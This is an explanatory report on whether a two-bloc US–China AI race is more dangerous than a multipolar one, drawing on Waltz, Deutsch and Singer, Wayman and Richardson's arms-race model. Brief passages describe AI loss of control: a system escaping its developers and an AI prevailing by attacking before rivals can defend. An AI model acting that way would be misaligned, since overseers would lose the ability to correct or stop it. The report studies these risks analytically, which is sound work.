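# Is a two-bloc AI race more dangerous than a multipolar one?

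## What is being compared, and which world do we live in now?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Each government has also begun to gather other states around its own AI initiative. People who study AI safety therefore need to consider whether frontier AI would develop more safely in a world of two camps, one behind Washington and one behind Beijing, or in a world of several independent powers and many developers.

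Writers on AI now draw on both sides of an older debate about war. In 1964 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers keep the peace better than several do, and in the same year Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite. The word "bipolar" was ambiguous even then, and AI makes it more so. It can describe how capability is divided among states, how closely other states have aligned with the leaders, or how many companies are competing, and a claim that is true in one of these senses may be false in another.

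### Two powers and two camps

The political scientist Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, separated power from alignment in 1984. He wrote four definitions, two for each.

A system is power bipolar when two hostile states are so far ahead of everyone else that neither needs help to defend itself. Wayman's example is the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when each could have absorbed a nuclear attack and still struck back. A system is power multipolar when capabilities are more evenly spread and hostility is still high.

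The other two definitions are based on which states are friendly with each other, regardless of their strength. In cluster bipolarity, Wayman's term for what others call alliance bipolarity, most or all states belong to one of two close-knit and mutually hostile camps. In its perfect form, every state is closer to each member of its own camp than to any member of the other. In cluster multipolarity, states are scattered more evenly, so many could act as go-betweens, and a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on the next.

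A system can combine either kind of power distribution with either kind of alignment. Wayman found all four combinations in the European system within about fifty years:

| | Alignments spread out | Nearly all states in two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Several leading powers | After the First World War, before Hitler's rise | The Second World War |
| Two dominant powers | The early 1970s | The early 1950s |

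The mixed cases matter most here. In the Second World War, almost every important state had joined one of two coalitions, yet Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each depended on the others to survive, so there were two camps but not two self-sufficient powers. By the early 1970s, the two superpowers were still far more powerful than the European states, but the alliances around them had partly broken up, and trade patterns had changed considerably more.

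Wayman also measured whether the two kinds of bipolarity occur together. For 1815 to 1965, he calculated the share of all major-power capabilities that the two strongest states held. He then counted blocs, defined as sets of states that all had defence pacts with one another, and compared the number of separate poles with the number of major powers. The correlation between the two measures was 0.01, which means they had almost no linear relationship.

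That result rests on between four and eight major powers, observed about every five years, with formal alliances as the measure of friendship. It also fits the Cold War poorly. Snyder and Diesing, two theorists whom Wayman discusses, held that two dominant powers tend to draw weaker states into clusters around them, and other researchers found that the two kinds of bipolarity rose and fell together after 1945. To reconcile these findings, Wayman suggests that concentration of power produces camps only above a very high threshold, which the world may have crossed in the late 1940s. This leaves the question fairly open for AI, since two leading AI powers do not by themselves create two camps, but an extreme enough lead might.

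Both definitions of bipolarity also include hostility. Two leading powers on good terms would not count as bipolar in Wayman's sense, however far ahead of the rest they were. Some of what people fear from a two-bloc AI race may therefore come from the hostility rather than from there being two blocs.

### The number of developers

Wayman did not need to count developers separately, because the capabilities he measured belonged to states, whereas frontier AI mostly belongs to companies. From here on, "developer" means a company or state project that trains frontier AI. One bloc may contain many developers.

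If every state joined either an American or a Chinese camp, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft would still compete with one another for the same customers and engineers. So would Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi in the Chinese camp. That makes a dozen companies in two blocs, even if not all of them are at the frontier in any given month. An engineer at Anthropic who worries that a rival will release first is as likely to be thinking of OpenAI as of DeepSeek.

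Governments could also merge their companies into single national projects, leaving two blocs with one developer each. A world of four or five independent powers with only one serious developer each would have fewer competitors than today's. Arguments for "two" over "many" often depend on whether the writer is counting blocs or developers. The argument that fewer competitors take more care over safety supports merging companies, but not dividing the world's states into camps.

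AI safety writers use "multipolar" in yet another sense, which this report does not use. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one artificial superintelligence or several will come to shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. They tentatively argue that several would be safer. They imagine that one new system in ten has values aligned with humanity's. A single dominant system would then have a ten per cent chance of being aligned, whereas in a large population of systems about a tenth would advocate for human beings. They grant that prolonged conflict among the systems could cause human casualties and undo this advantage.

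The poles in that argument are AI systems acting on their own behalf, while the poles in the comparison between two blocs and several powers are governments and companies. The philosophers' conclusion therefore does not transfer, since two blocs could end up with one dominant AI system or with thousands. The lag between leading developers is relevant to both debates, however. In the philosophers' simplest model, a single system prevails whenever it can mount an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence.

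### What "dangerous" covers

"Dangerous" can refer to at least three different harms. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. Competition affects this risk because a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to shorten safety testing, or to release a system whose behaviour its own staff do not yet understand.

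Another is deliberate violence between states. A government that expects its rival's AI to give it a decisive military advantage might sabotage the rival's data centres, or attack while it still can. This could happen even if the AI systems work as intended, because the harm comes from what governments believe the systems will soon make possible.

The third harm is a failure to agree on limits. Governments might all prefer a slower pace, or a ban on certain uses, and still not reach an agreement or not trust each other to keep it. This failure may cause no immediate damage, but it leaves the other two dangers as high as they were.

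An arrangement can reduce one of these harms and increase another. A bloc that put all its frontier work into a single state project would relieve the commercial pressure to skimp on testing, but it would also give its rival one obvious target. Two governments may find it easier to draft a treaty than ten would, but they may also watch each other more intently than ten could. Research on war has met the same difficulty, since power bipolarity went with smaller wars in Wayman's data, while alliance bipolarity went with more war in the twentieth century. Whether a two-bloc race is "more dangerous" therefore depends on how much weight each harm gets.

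### Capability and developers in late 2026

The world is close to bipolar in AI capability. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, puts the United States and China "firmly in the lead" in frontier AI, with most research, investment, computing power, talent and new products centred on those two markets. This roughly fits Wayman's test for states. He classed a system as power bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities.

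The gap between the United States and China is separate from their lead over everyone else. Analysts usually measure this gap by how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one on the same tests. This figure changes with each release and with the choice of tests, and it leaves out systems that companies have not shown to outsiders. The gap matters because, if it were wide enough, there would be one leading power instead of two, and most of what Waltz and his critics wrote about bipolarity would have little relevance.

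Wayman's power bipolarity also requires that the leaders can do without allies. Nuclear deterrence still gives the United States and China something like that independence in ordinary defence, but AI depends on chips, minerals, specialised machinery and electricity, and no country controls all of them. When the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries in November 2026, it conceded that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reported. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the American government's official name for AI since an executive order by President Trump.) If the department is right, the leading AI power depends on its partners in a way that the superpowers of the 1960s did not, and the present fits Wayman's definition less closely than the concentration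 of talent and computing power would suggest.

Chatham House expects AI competition to become more multipolar, because defence and dual-use AI is booming in places such as the European Union, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and because governments increasingly want to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. A fall in AI companies' valuations could add to this by moving money from the costly frontier to cheaper open-source models. But Chatham House also divides the competition into three races: to build the most advanced systems, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. Smaller actors stand to gain in the last two. Chatham House calls its forecast speculative, and the forecast is largely about the market for AI, so it could prove right even if the smaller countries with thriving industries in drone software and medical tools remain nowhere near the frontier.

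In late 2026 there are many AI developers, and most of the leading commercial ones are based in the two leading countries. Chatham House describes a rise of "patriotic tech", in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft pursue contracts with the American defence department and allied ministries and present their work as support for American aims. So far this has tied competing companies more closely to the same state without reducing their number.

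### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The evidence on how countries are aligning is newer and harder to interpret. There are now two groupings, one American and one Chinese, and commentators often present them as rivals.

The American grouping is Pax Silica. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It focuses on supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. When the Philippines joined in April 2026, for instance, the commitment came with a 4,000-acre industrial economic zone on Luzon (Asia Society, 2026). The declaration does not mention China in its title or aims, but American officials have been open about the purpose,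 which Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes as reducing global dependence on China.

On 15 November 2026 ten participants, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. In the text, which Tulsa Today reproduced, they agree on the need to protect sensitive technologies whose theft or transfer would help "hostile actors", and the ports, networks and energy systems on which AI supply chains run. They also resolve to set up working groups. Five are proposed, including one on the security and resilience of AI and one on "pro-innovation" policy. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" simply means artificial intelligence, so the declaration's many references to it do not necessarily describe a plan to build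 something more advanced.

China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Chinese officials proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, meant to promote international cooperation and global governance of AI and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair". *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesman later described capacity building in the Global South as a main focus.

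Pax Silica is a supply-chain coalition and WAICO is a governance body. Neither is a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The San Francisco text contains no commitment to pool computing power or train a model together. WAICO's members intend to run joint scientific and educational projects, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, but these are much less than a shared programme to develop frontier AI.

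Neither does much for safety yet. On the American side, the policy text that most directly concerns AI is the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate June 2026 declaration signed by 35 countries. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. WAICO includes safety in its stated aims but is only starting work. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that Iranian delegates at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, were still proposing that it set up a department for AI ethics.

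Membership is less clear-cut than either side's announcements suggest. Asia Society counted 24 Pax Silica signatories at the June 2026 summit, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Totals vary partly because there are several ways to belong. The European Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), but Germany, Greece and some other members are also listed under their own names. Estonia signed the statement on AI but is only an observer in Pax Silica itself (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026).

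AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that WAICO's first 29 members included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The fullest list is in the car site Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, and its regional totals match AsiaOne's. No G7 or EU country is on it. Eight more governments, including those of Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total had reached 38. China's legislature has ratified the agreement. Klerk.ru says it takes effect on 26 November 2026, although that may be the date of Russia's acceptance only.

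At least one state, Kazakhstan, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, three weeks after The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named it among the members of Pax Silica. China has been trying to add to the overlap. Its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, and Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* relays a Brussels report of a similar offer to the European Commission. Invitations are easy to make, and China may not expect either to accept. Still, one would not expect the leader of a closed bloc to make them, and China and the United States also announced an AI dialogue in September.

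These groupings do not amount to alliance bipolarity by Wayman's definition. Most or all states would have to belong to one camp or the other, but the known signatories, even with every EU member included, make up fewer than half of the 193 members of the United Nations. Neither grouping is a defence pact, which was Wayman's test for a bloc, although Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom are American military allies under older treaties.

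Counting countries is a poor guide in any case. Wayman objected to a rival index of alliances that gave a tiny cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO, and he counted only the major powers in his own. By that reasoning, Lesotho's signature in Shanghai matters less than the positions of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make equipment and chips that frontier developers need. All three are in Pax Silica. Among the states that matter most to AI production, the American camp is tighter than the raw totals suggest, and China's camp has no obvious counterpart to that group.

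Of Wayman's four cases, the closest to today is probably Europe in the early 1970s, when two powers were well ahead and other states had a good deal of room between them. But the camps were breaking up then, whereas today's are growing. Pax Silica went from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, and WAICO went from none to 38 in less than four months.

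## Why might two great powers be safer than several?

Waltz's case for two great powers is about power bipolarity, so it applies even if other states have not joined a camp. He first made it in his 1964 essay *The Stability of a Bipolar World* and built it into a general theory in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. He restated it in 1988 in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, after the United States and the Soviet Union had been enemies for four decades without going to war with each other.

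Waltz starts from anarchy, in the political scientist's sense that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state must therefore protect itself, and the weapons or alliances that make one state feel safer usually make others feel less safe. Even states that want only to survive will arm against one another, so Waltz does not assume that governments are greedy or warlike. He also leaves out their ideologies and forms of government, much as an economist can predict something about a market from the number of firms without studying each one. He asks how the number of great powers changes the chance of war.

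### Fewer chances to misjudge

In his 1979 book, Waltz distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength to match a rival's, from external balancing, in which it gains allies. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he notes that states do both when there are more than two great powers. When there are only two, no ally is strong enough to change the outcome much, so each power relies mainly on its own efforts. Waltz thought internal balancing safer because a government is less likely to misjudge its strength against one rival than to misjudge the strength and loyalty of a coalition.

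The balance of strength is easier to estimate with two great powers than with several. Two powers form only one pair, while five form ten pairs, and there are fifteen ways to divide all five into two opposing sides. A government judging whether an attack would succeed has to guess which of those line-ups it will face, and some powers might stay out altogether. Waltz points out that before the two world wars, Bethmann Hollweg and Hitler could each hope that Germany's opponents would fail to unite.

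With two powers it is also clear who has to respond to a threat, whereas each of several powers may hope that another will deal with it. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could call Czechoslovakia a faraway country about which the British knew nothing. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not say the same about Korea, because a gain for the Soviet side looked like an American loss. In his 1964 essay, Waltz described a world with two powers as one without peripheries.

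For this reason, Waltz found the absence of crises more worrying than their presence. A crisis means that one state has resisted a change another was trying to make. When communist guerrillas fought in Greece, the United States answered with the Truman Doctrine, a promise to support governments under such pressure. When the Western powers planned a West German state, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. These confrontations were frightening, but they left neither side in much doubt about what the other would resist.

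### Suez and the freedom to overrule allies

Waltz also thought that when there were only two great powers, allies were less able to pull one into war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary, because if its ally collapsed, it would be alone in the middle of Europe. The partners were close enough in strength that each needed the others, so any of them could commit its side to a war and none could control the rest.

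Waltz contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after its government nationalised the Suez Canal, without first consulting the United States. Washington refused to back them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, which soon withdrew. It could do this because Britain and France depended on American protection far more than the United States depended on them. Waltz concludes that fixed alignments give a bloc's leader more freedom, since it need not shape its strategy to please allies that have no real alternative.

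All of this assumes that the two powers are largely self-sufficient, as they were in the Cold War. Both were the size of continents and had varied resources. They did a smaller share of their business abroad than Britain, France and Germany had at their peaks, and they had few economic ties to each other. Waltz thought this separation also helped keep the peace, because it gave them less to quarrel about.

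### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz argued that two powers will respond to each other too often and too strongly if each treats the other's gain as its own loss. Several powers tend instead to misjudge who will oppose them, or to leave a threat unanswered until only a large war can stop it.

Waltz thought miscalculation was the greater evil because it lets events run on until they bring the great powers to war. Overreaction costs at worst "only money for unnecessary arms and possibly the fighting of limited wars". This is a harsh trade-off, since the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people. It looks acceptable only when compared with the world wars, as Waltz intended.

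Waltz also believed that a rivalry between two powers tended to correct itself. With only one serious opponent, each government could see the dangers of recklessness and the benefits of a measured response. He thought that two countries known for impulsive behaviour had become cautious in the cases that mattered most. John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power rivalry, doubts that Waltz's theory supports this much optimism. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he points out that Waltz rejected the assumption that states act rationally, and argues that a world of often reckless states would be more competitive than the one Waltz describes. The self-correction Waltz expected depends on leaders weighing the consequences of their actions, which his theory does not guarantee.

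### The nuclear-weapons objection

The argument rests on one case, which is its obvious weakness. Waltz compares several centuries of politics among many powers with a single rivalry that had lasted about forty years when he wrote in 1988. He replies, in effect, that he is arguing from a mechanism, which can be sound even if it has been tested only once. But the older record is also less one-sided than his contrast between 1914 and 1956 suggests, since it includes a case in which a third power helped to prevent a war. Waltz himself, discussing why democracies rarely fight each other, mentions that Britain and France stayed at peace when they clashed over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, because both were worried about Germany.

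Nuclear weapons make the single case even harder to interpret. They arrived in 1945, at almost the same time as bipolarity, so either could explain the peace that followed. In 1988 Waltz conceded that it was difficult to believe bipolarity alone had produced that peace. He wrote that the two sides distrusted each other so deeply that one of their crises might well have led to war in earlier times. He credited nuclear weapons with the rest. When only conventional weapons are involved, he argued, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win, but to attack a nuclear power it would need to be certain of success, because even a possibility of retaliation puts everything at risk.

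Waltz put the probability of a major war between nuclear-armed states close to zero, for reasons that do not depend on there being only two of them. He also thought that even without nuclear weapons, the memory of the Second World War, the existence of only two great powers and the destructiveness of modern conventional weapons would have made a third world war harder to start. But the great powers did not go back to fighting one another after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that bipolarity was not necessary for the peace, although it may have helped.

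Waltz's explanation of why nuclear weapons had this effect matters for AI. He calls conventional weapons relative because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with its rival's, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding to them. He calls nuclear weapons absolute because once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add nothing to its security.

AI looks more like a conventional weapon in this respect, because nobody has identified a level of AI capability that would keep a state safe regardless of what its rival had. If AI can speed up the development of better AI, a small lead could also quickly become a large one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, like Waltz, treat states as self-reliant. They expect states to guard their relative power, which could lead them to race for AI capabilities in destabilising ways.

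A lead like that might even weaken nuclear deterrence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that rapid AI growth could undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. The danger would be greatest if one side expected to fall behind for good, since in Dale Copeland's theory, fear of decline drives great powers into major wars.

The same paper proposes that states exchange assurances about their AI work. A state could promise that its AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among major states, or only that it will not threaten another state's sovereignty, in particular by undermining its nuclear deterrent. On Waltz's account, the narrower promise would preserve most of what keeps nuclear powers at peace, because deterrence depends on being able to retaliate, not on equal strength. It is probably also easier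 to ask of a leading state, which would not have to give up its lead.

Reaching "enough" might not end the competition. Waltz observed that the superpowers kept building nuclear weapons long after more weapons could make them safer. His theory could not explain this, and he thought the cause lay inside the two countries.

### When building up means building better AI

Internal balancing works differently when a state does it by building frontier AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats that recommendation and President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of a wider American narrative that a race is already under way. A government that believes this will respond to a rival's progress by trying to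 move faster itself.

In Waltz's theory, that response helps keep the peace because neither side falls far behind or has to depend on unreliable allies. With AI, it may also make it more likely that one side accidentally loses control of its own system. Nuclear arsenals carried accident risks too, but a state could add another hundred warheads of a known design with little doubt about how they would behave. A more capable AI system may act in ways its developer has not seen before, and a race leaves little time to find out whether it will.

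This changes the trade-off between overreaction and miscalculation. Suppose, for illustration, that two powers overreact ten times for every time that several powers miscalculate and start a great war. Two powers are then safer only if the average overreaction does less than a tenth of the harm of such a war. Buying unneeded missiles does far less harm than that. A rushed AI project with a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a great war would also fall below that limit in expected harm, but one with a twenty per cent chance would exceed it. Whether Waltz's ranking of the two errors holds for AI therefore depends on how likely a rushed project is to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

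The self-correction that Waltz saw in the Cold War may also be weaker in an AI race. A reckless move over Berlin risked an immediate response from the other superpower, and both governments knew it. A developer that cuts its safety testing short faces no such response, and a rival that sees the faster release may cut its own testing too.

This objection has limits, because states can balance against each other's AI without racing at the frontier. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. A government could strengthen itself by spreading existing systems through its economy, or by hardening its networks and military command systems against attack. Overreacting in these ways would mostly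 cost money, as Waltz assumed.

How much a two-power rivalry speeds up frontier work depends partly on whether leaders believe that whoever is first wins everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives American leaders a reason to doubt that they should race even if they believe this, since at most one party could win and it might not be the United States.

Having more great powers would not necessarily slow the race either. Each could rely partly on allies, and so might feel less need to match every advance by itself. But each could also start its own frontier programme. The objection weakens Waltz's case for two powers, but it does not show that several would be safer.

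### What each side can see

Waltz was confident that two rivals would judge each other's strength fairly well. That was reasonable for missiles, because from the 1960s onwards each side could count the other's silos in satellite photographs. But in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, even though they had only one rival to study.

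AI capability is harder to measure. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show what the AI systems trained there can do. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the opacity of AI systems is a lasting feature of the technology. If so, better intelligence-gathering will help only up to a point, because a spy who obtained a developer's internal reports would learn only what the developer understood.

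Researchers have proposed technical ways to reduce the uncertainty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could, in some cases, let a state verify that another state's AI systems do not threaten its security. The hardware could also make large new training runs require approval from several governments. This would reassure states more than counting silos by satellite, but unlike satellite surveillance, it would need the cooperation of the state under inspection. Until such hardware exists, each side has a reason to assume the worst, which makes overreaction more likely. Five powers would face the same problem with more rivals to assess, so Waltz's comparison holds on this point, even though his confidence looks misplaced.

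A rival's moves are also harder to identify than they were in the Cold War. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on Chinese military writers' responses to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman skill at the board game Go. The writers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. If Beijing still interprets private releases this way, it may see a product launch that one American company timed to beat another as an act of national policy.

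Because each country has several developers, such launches are frequent, and each one could prompt the other government to overreact. Waltz's two powers were reacting to the other government's decisions, not to those of individual developers.

In a two-power race, each power knows who its main enemy is and watches it closely. This helps little if an AI system escapes its developers' control, because that system could come from one of the power's own companies. A government preoccupied with its rival may even be slower to notice the escape.

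### Chips and the limits of self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency is the premise that fits AI worst. American companies design the leading AI chips but rely heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them, using Dutch machines. China has spent years trying to replace the foreign chips and equipment that American export controls deny it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes the relationship between the two countries as a mixture of rivalry, coexistence and mutual dependence. Waltz thought the superpowers had fewer occasions for dispute because their economies were separate. The United States and China have more to dispute, including chips and minerals.

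Dependence on suppliers also affects whether Washington could repeat what it did at Suez. Some proposals for limiting AI assume it could. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could build a system of restraint around a US-China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies. It adds that this would be harder if other states were less clearly aligned with either power, or if AI development spread to more countries, since more governments would then have to agree.

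During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States needed very little from Britain that it could not get elsewhere. Its Dutch, Japanese and South Korean AI suppliers would be harder to replace today. Their governments still rely on American military protection, so Washington would probably prevail in a serious dispute, perhaps even one over an ally's own frontier AI programme. But it would have to bargain more than it did with Britain, and a supplier could slow American AI development by withholding its cooperation.

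China's partners include no comparable group of suppliers, so they have less leverage over Beijing, but bringing them into an agreement would also add less to what it could promise.

Both governments are trying to make more of their own chips. If they succeed, they will be more like the self-reliant powers Waltz described, and their allies will find it harder to resist them. Each would also lose one reason for restraint, because it would have less to fear from a conflict that destroyed foreign factories it no longer needed.

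## Why might several powers be safer than two?

Waltz thought that two rival powers kept the peace because each watched the other closely and responded to whatever it did. The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer thought that such a concentrated rivalry was itself dangerous. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), they argued that war should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles towards several.

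Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential features, with no single nation dominating, most nations surviving and no large-scale war. These criteria all concern relations between states. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the balance between governments might not change at first, so their argument that several powers are more stable than two applies to that danger only indirectly, through the effect of rivalry on how much care governments and developers take.

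### More pairs of states

A system of n states contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so each new power adds more pairs than the one before it. Every extra pair is another possible quarrel, which at first seems like a reason to prefer two powers.

Deutsch and Singer reply that when there are only two sides, every dispute sets the same opponents against each other, and each side comes to see the other simply as the enemy. When there are several, the sides can change from one issue to the next. Wayman gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but shared a hostility to Israel that drew them closer than they would otherwise have been. Political scientists call such links cross-cutting ties. A government that expects to need a rival's help later has a reason not to push the present dispute too far.

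More pairs of states make cross-cutting ties possible but do not guarantee them. If five states split into a camp of two and a camp of three, six of the ten pairs are opponents and four are allies, and no state has a partner in the other camp. Such ties therefore depend more on how states align than on how many great powers there are.

Wayman thinks Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer on this point partly because they used words differently. Waltz was defending a concentration of power in two states, while Deutsch and Singer were defending loose alignments. Both views could be right, in which case the safest arrangement might be two dominant powers without two camps around them.

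Cross-cutting ties can also make things worse. A state under pressure on one issue may inflame a dispute over another to split the coalition against it. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which faced Arab distaste for communism and won favour with militant Arab governments by arming them against Israel. In the AI race, Beijing would benefit from any quarrel, even one unrelated to AI, that divided Washington from its Dutch or South Korean suppliers.

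More states also mean more possible coalitions. In the standard bargaining model of war, two states always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys part of what they are dividing. They fight only if they are hiding information or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that this conclusion holds only for two bargainers. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when nobody hides anything and promises are reliable. A rough explanation is that any two of the three can offer each other a better deal at the expense of the third.

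*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that systems with three powers are more warlike than those with two or with more than three. The two weaker powers usually combine against the strongest, and when one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to exploit its weakness. The argument rests on three ancient systems, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century, which are weak evidence for predictions about states with nuclear weapons. But if the argument is right, it matters for AI, because a world with two leading AI powers would probably have three before it had five.

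### Dividing attention

Deutsch and Singer also argued that a government has limited attention for foreign affairs, and that only part of it is available for conflict. They supposed that a dispute needs some minimum share of a government's attention before it can escalate towards war. As the number of powers grows, the share available for any one rival shrinks and may fall below that minimum.

With two powers, each gives the other all of its attention. With five, each power has four rivals and, if it divides its attention evenly, gives each one 25 per cent. If escalation required 30 per cent of a power's attention (a figure chosen only for illustration), no rivalry among the five would get enough attention to escalate.

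But governments do not divide their attention evenly. In a world of five AI powers, the United States might spend four-fifths of its effort on China and split the rest among the other three. The most dangerous rivalry would then be almost as intense as in a two-power race.

Waltz agreed that attention would be divided but thought this was dangerous, because distracted governments miscalculate. Wayman thinks only evidence can settle the disagreement. He also points out that either kind of bipolarity is enough to concentrate attention, since a state will watch the one other great power or the one hostile camp. Attention spreads out only when power and alignments are both dispersed. Two countries are well ahead in AI capability, so the argument from divided attention hardly applies at present, even though many states have not joined either side.

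### What Richardson's equation adds

An older model of arms races makes it possible to check how much dividing attention would achieve. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. For a state with arms x, facing a rival with arms y, his equation is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left-hand side is the speed at which the state's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the burden of existing arms, which slows further growth. The constant g stands for grievances, which make the state arm regardless of what its rival has. The same equation, with x and y swapped, describes the rival.

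If k is 0.3, a is 1 and g is 1, in arbitrary units, two identical states stop adding arms when 0.3x − x + 1 = 0, at about 1.43 units each. If there are four such states and each responds fully to all three rivals, the reaction term triples to 0.9x and each state settles at 10 units. If each instead splits its original response equally among its three rivals, reacting to each at a rate of 0.1, the total reaction is 0.3x again and each settles at about 1.43 units.

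| Powers | Pairs | Arms per power if each responds fully to every rival | Arms per power if each splits one response among its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 6 | 10.00 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 10 | Grows without limit | 1.43 |

With five powers and full responses, the combined reaction (1.2) is larger than the fatigue (1), so every increase provokes a bigger one, even though any two of the five would settle down on their own. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can also be unstable together although each pair is stable.

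Dividing attention calms each rivalry in this example, since a state reacts to any one rival at a third of the old rate. But each state still ends up with 1.43 units of arms, the same as when there were two states, so four states hold 5.71 units in total, compared with 2.86 for two.

Each state would arm less only if some of the attention were lost altogether. If each of the four states reacted to each rival at a rate of only 0.05, each would settle at about 1.18 units. Deutsch and Singer's minimum share of attention could lower the rate in this way. If a rivalry below the minimum produced no reaction at all, the reaction rate k would fall to zero and each state would hold 1 unit because of its grievances alone. Whether several powers would arm less than two therefore depends on whether governments stop reacting to rivals they have little time for or still react a little to each.

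Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so its target rose with every ship that either of them added. This policy was closer to responding fully to each rival than to splitting one response between them.

The equation does not reliably describe how states behave in general. Smith concludes that military spending figures offer only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan had seemed a better case than most, but the pattern broke down after 1997, around the time both went nuclear. Some critics think that domestic pressures drive weapons programmes much more than foreign ones do. Richardson himself said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The worked example shows what follows from the attention argument if governments do behave as the equation describes.

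### Computing clusters and officials' time

Richardson and his successors wrote about ships, soldiers and missiles, so applying the attention argument to AI is an inference. An army division stationed on one border cannot defend another, so a state that divides its army among three rivals threatens each with only part of it. In the example above, each rival would face about 0.48 units instead of 1.43.

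A computing cluster does not have to be divided in this way. If the United States builds one to stay ahead of China, it can use the systems trained there against any other rival, and the other rivals know this. Having more rivals would not make an American build-up less threatening to any one of them, so this part of the attention argument is much weaker for AI than for armies.

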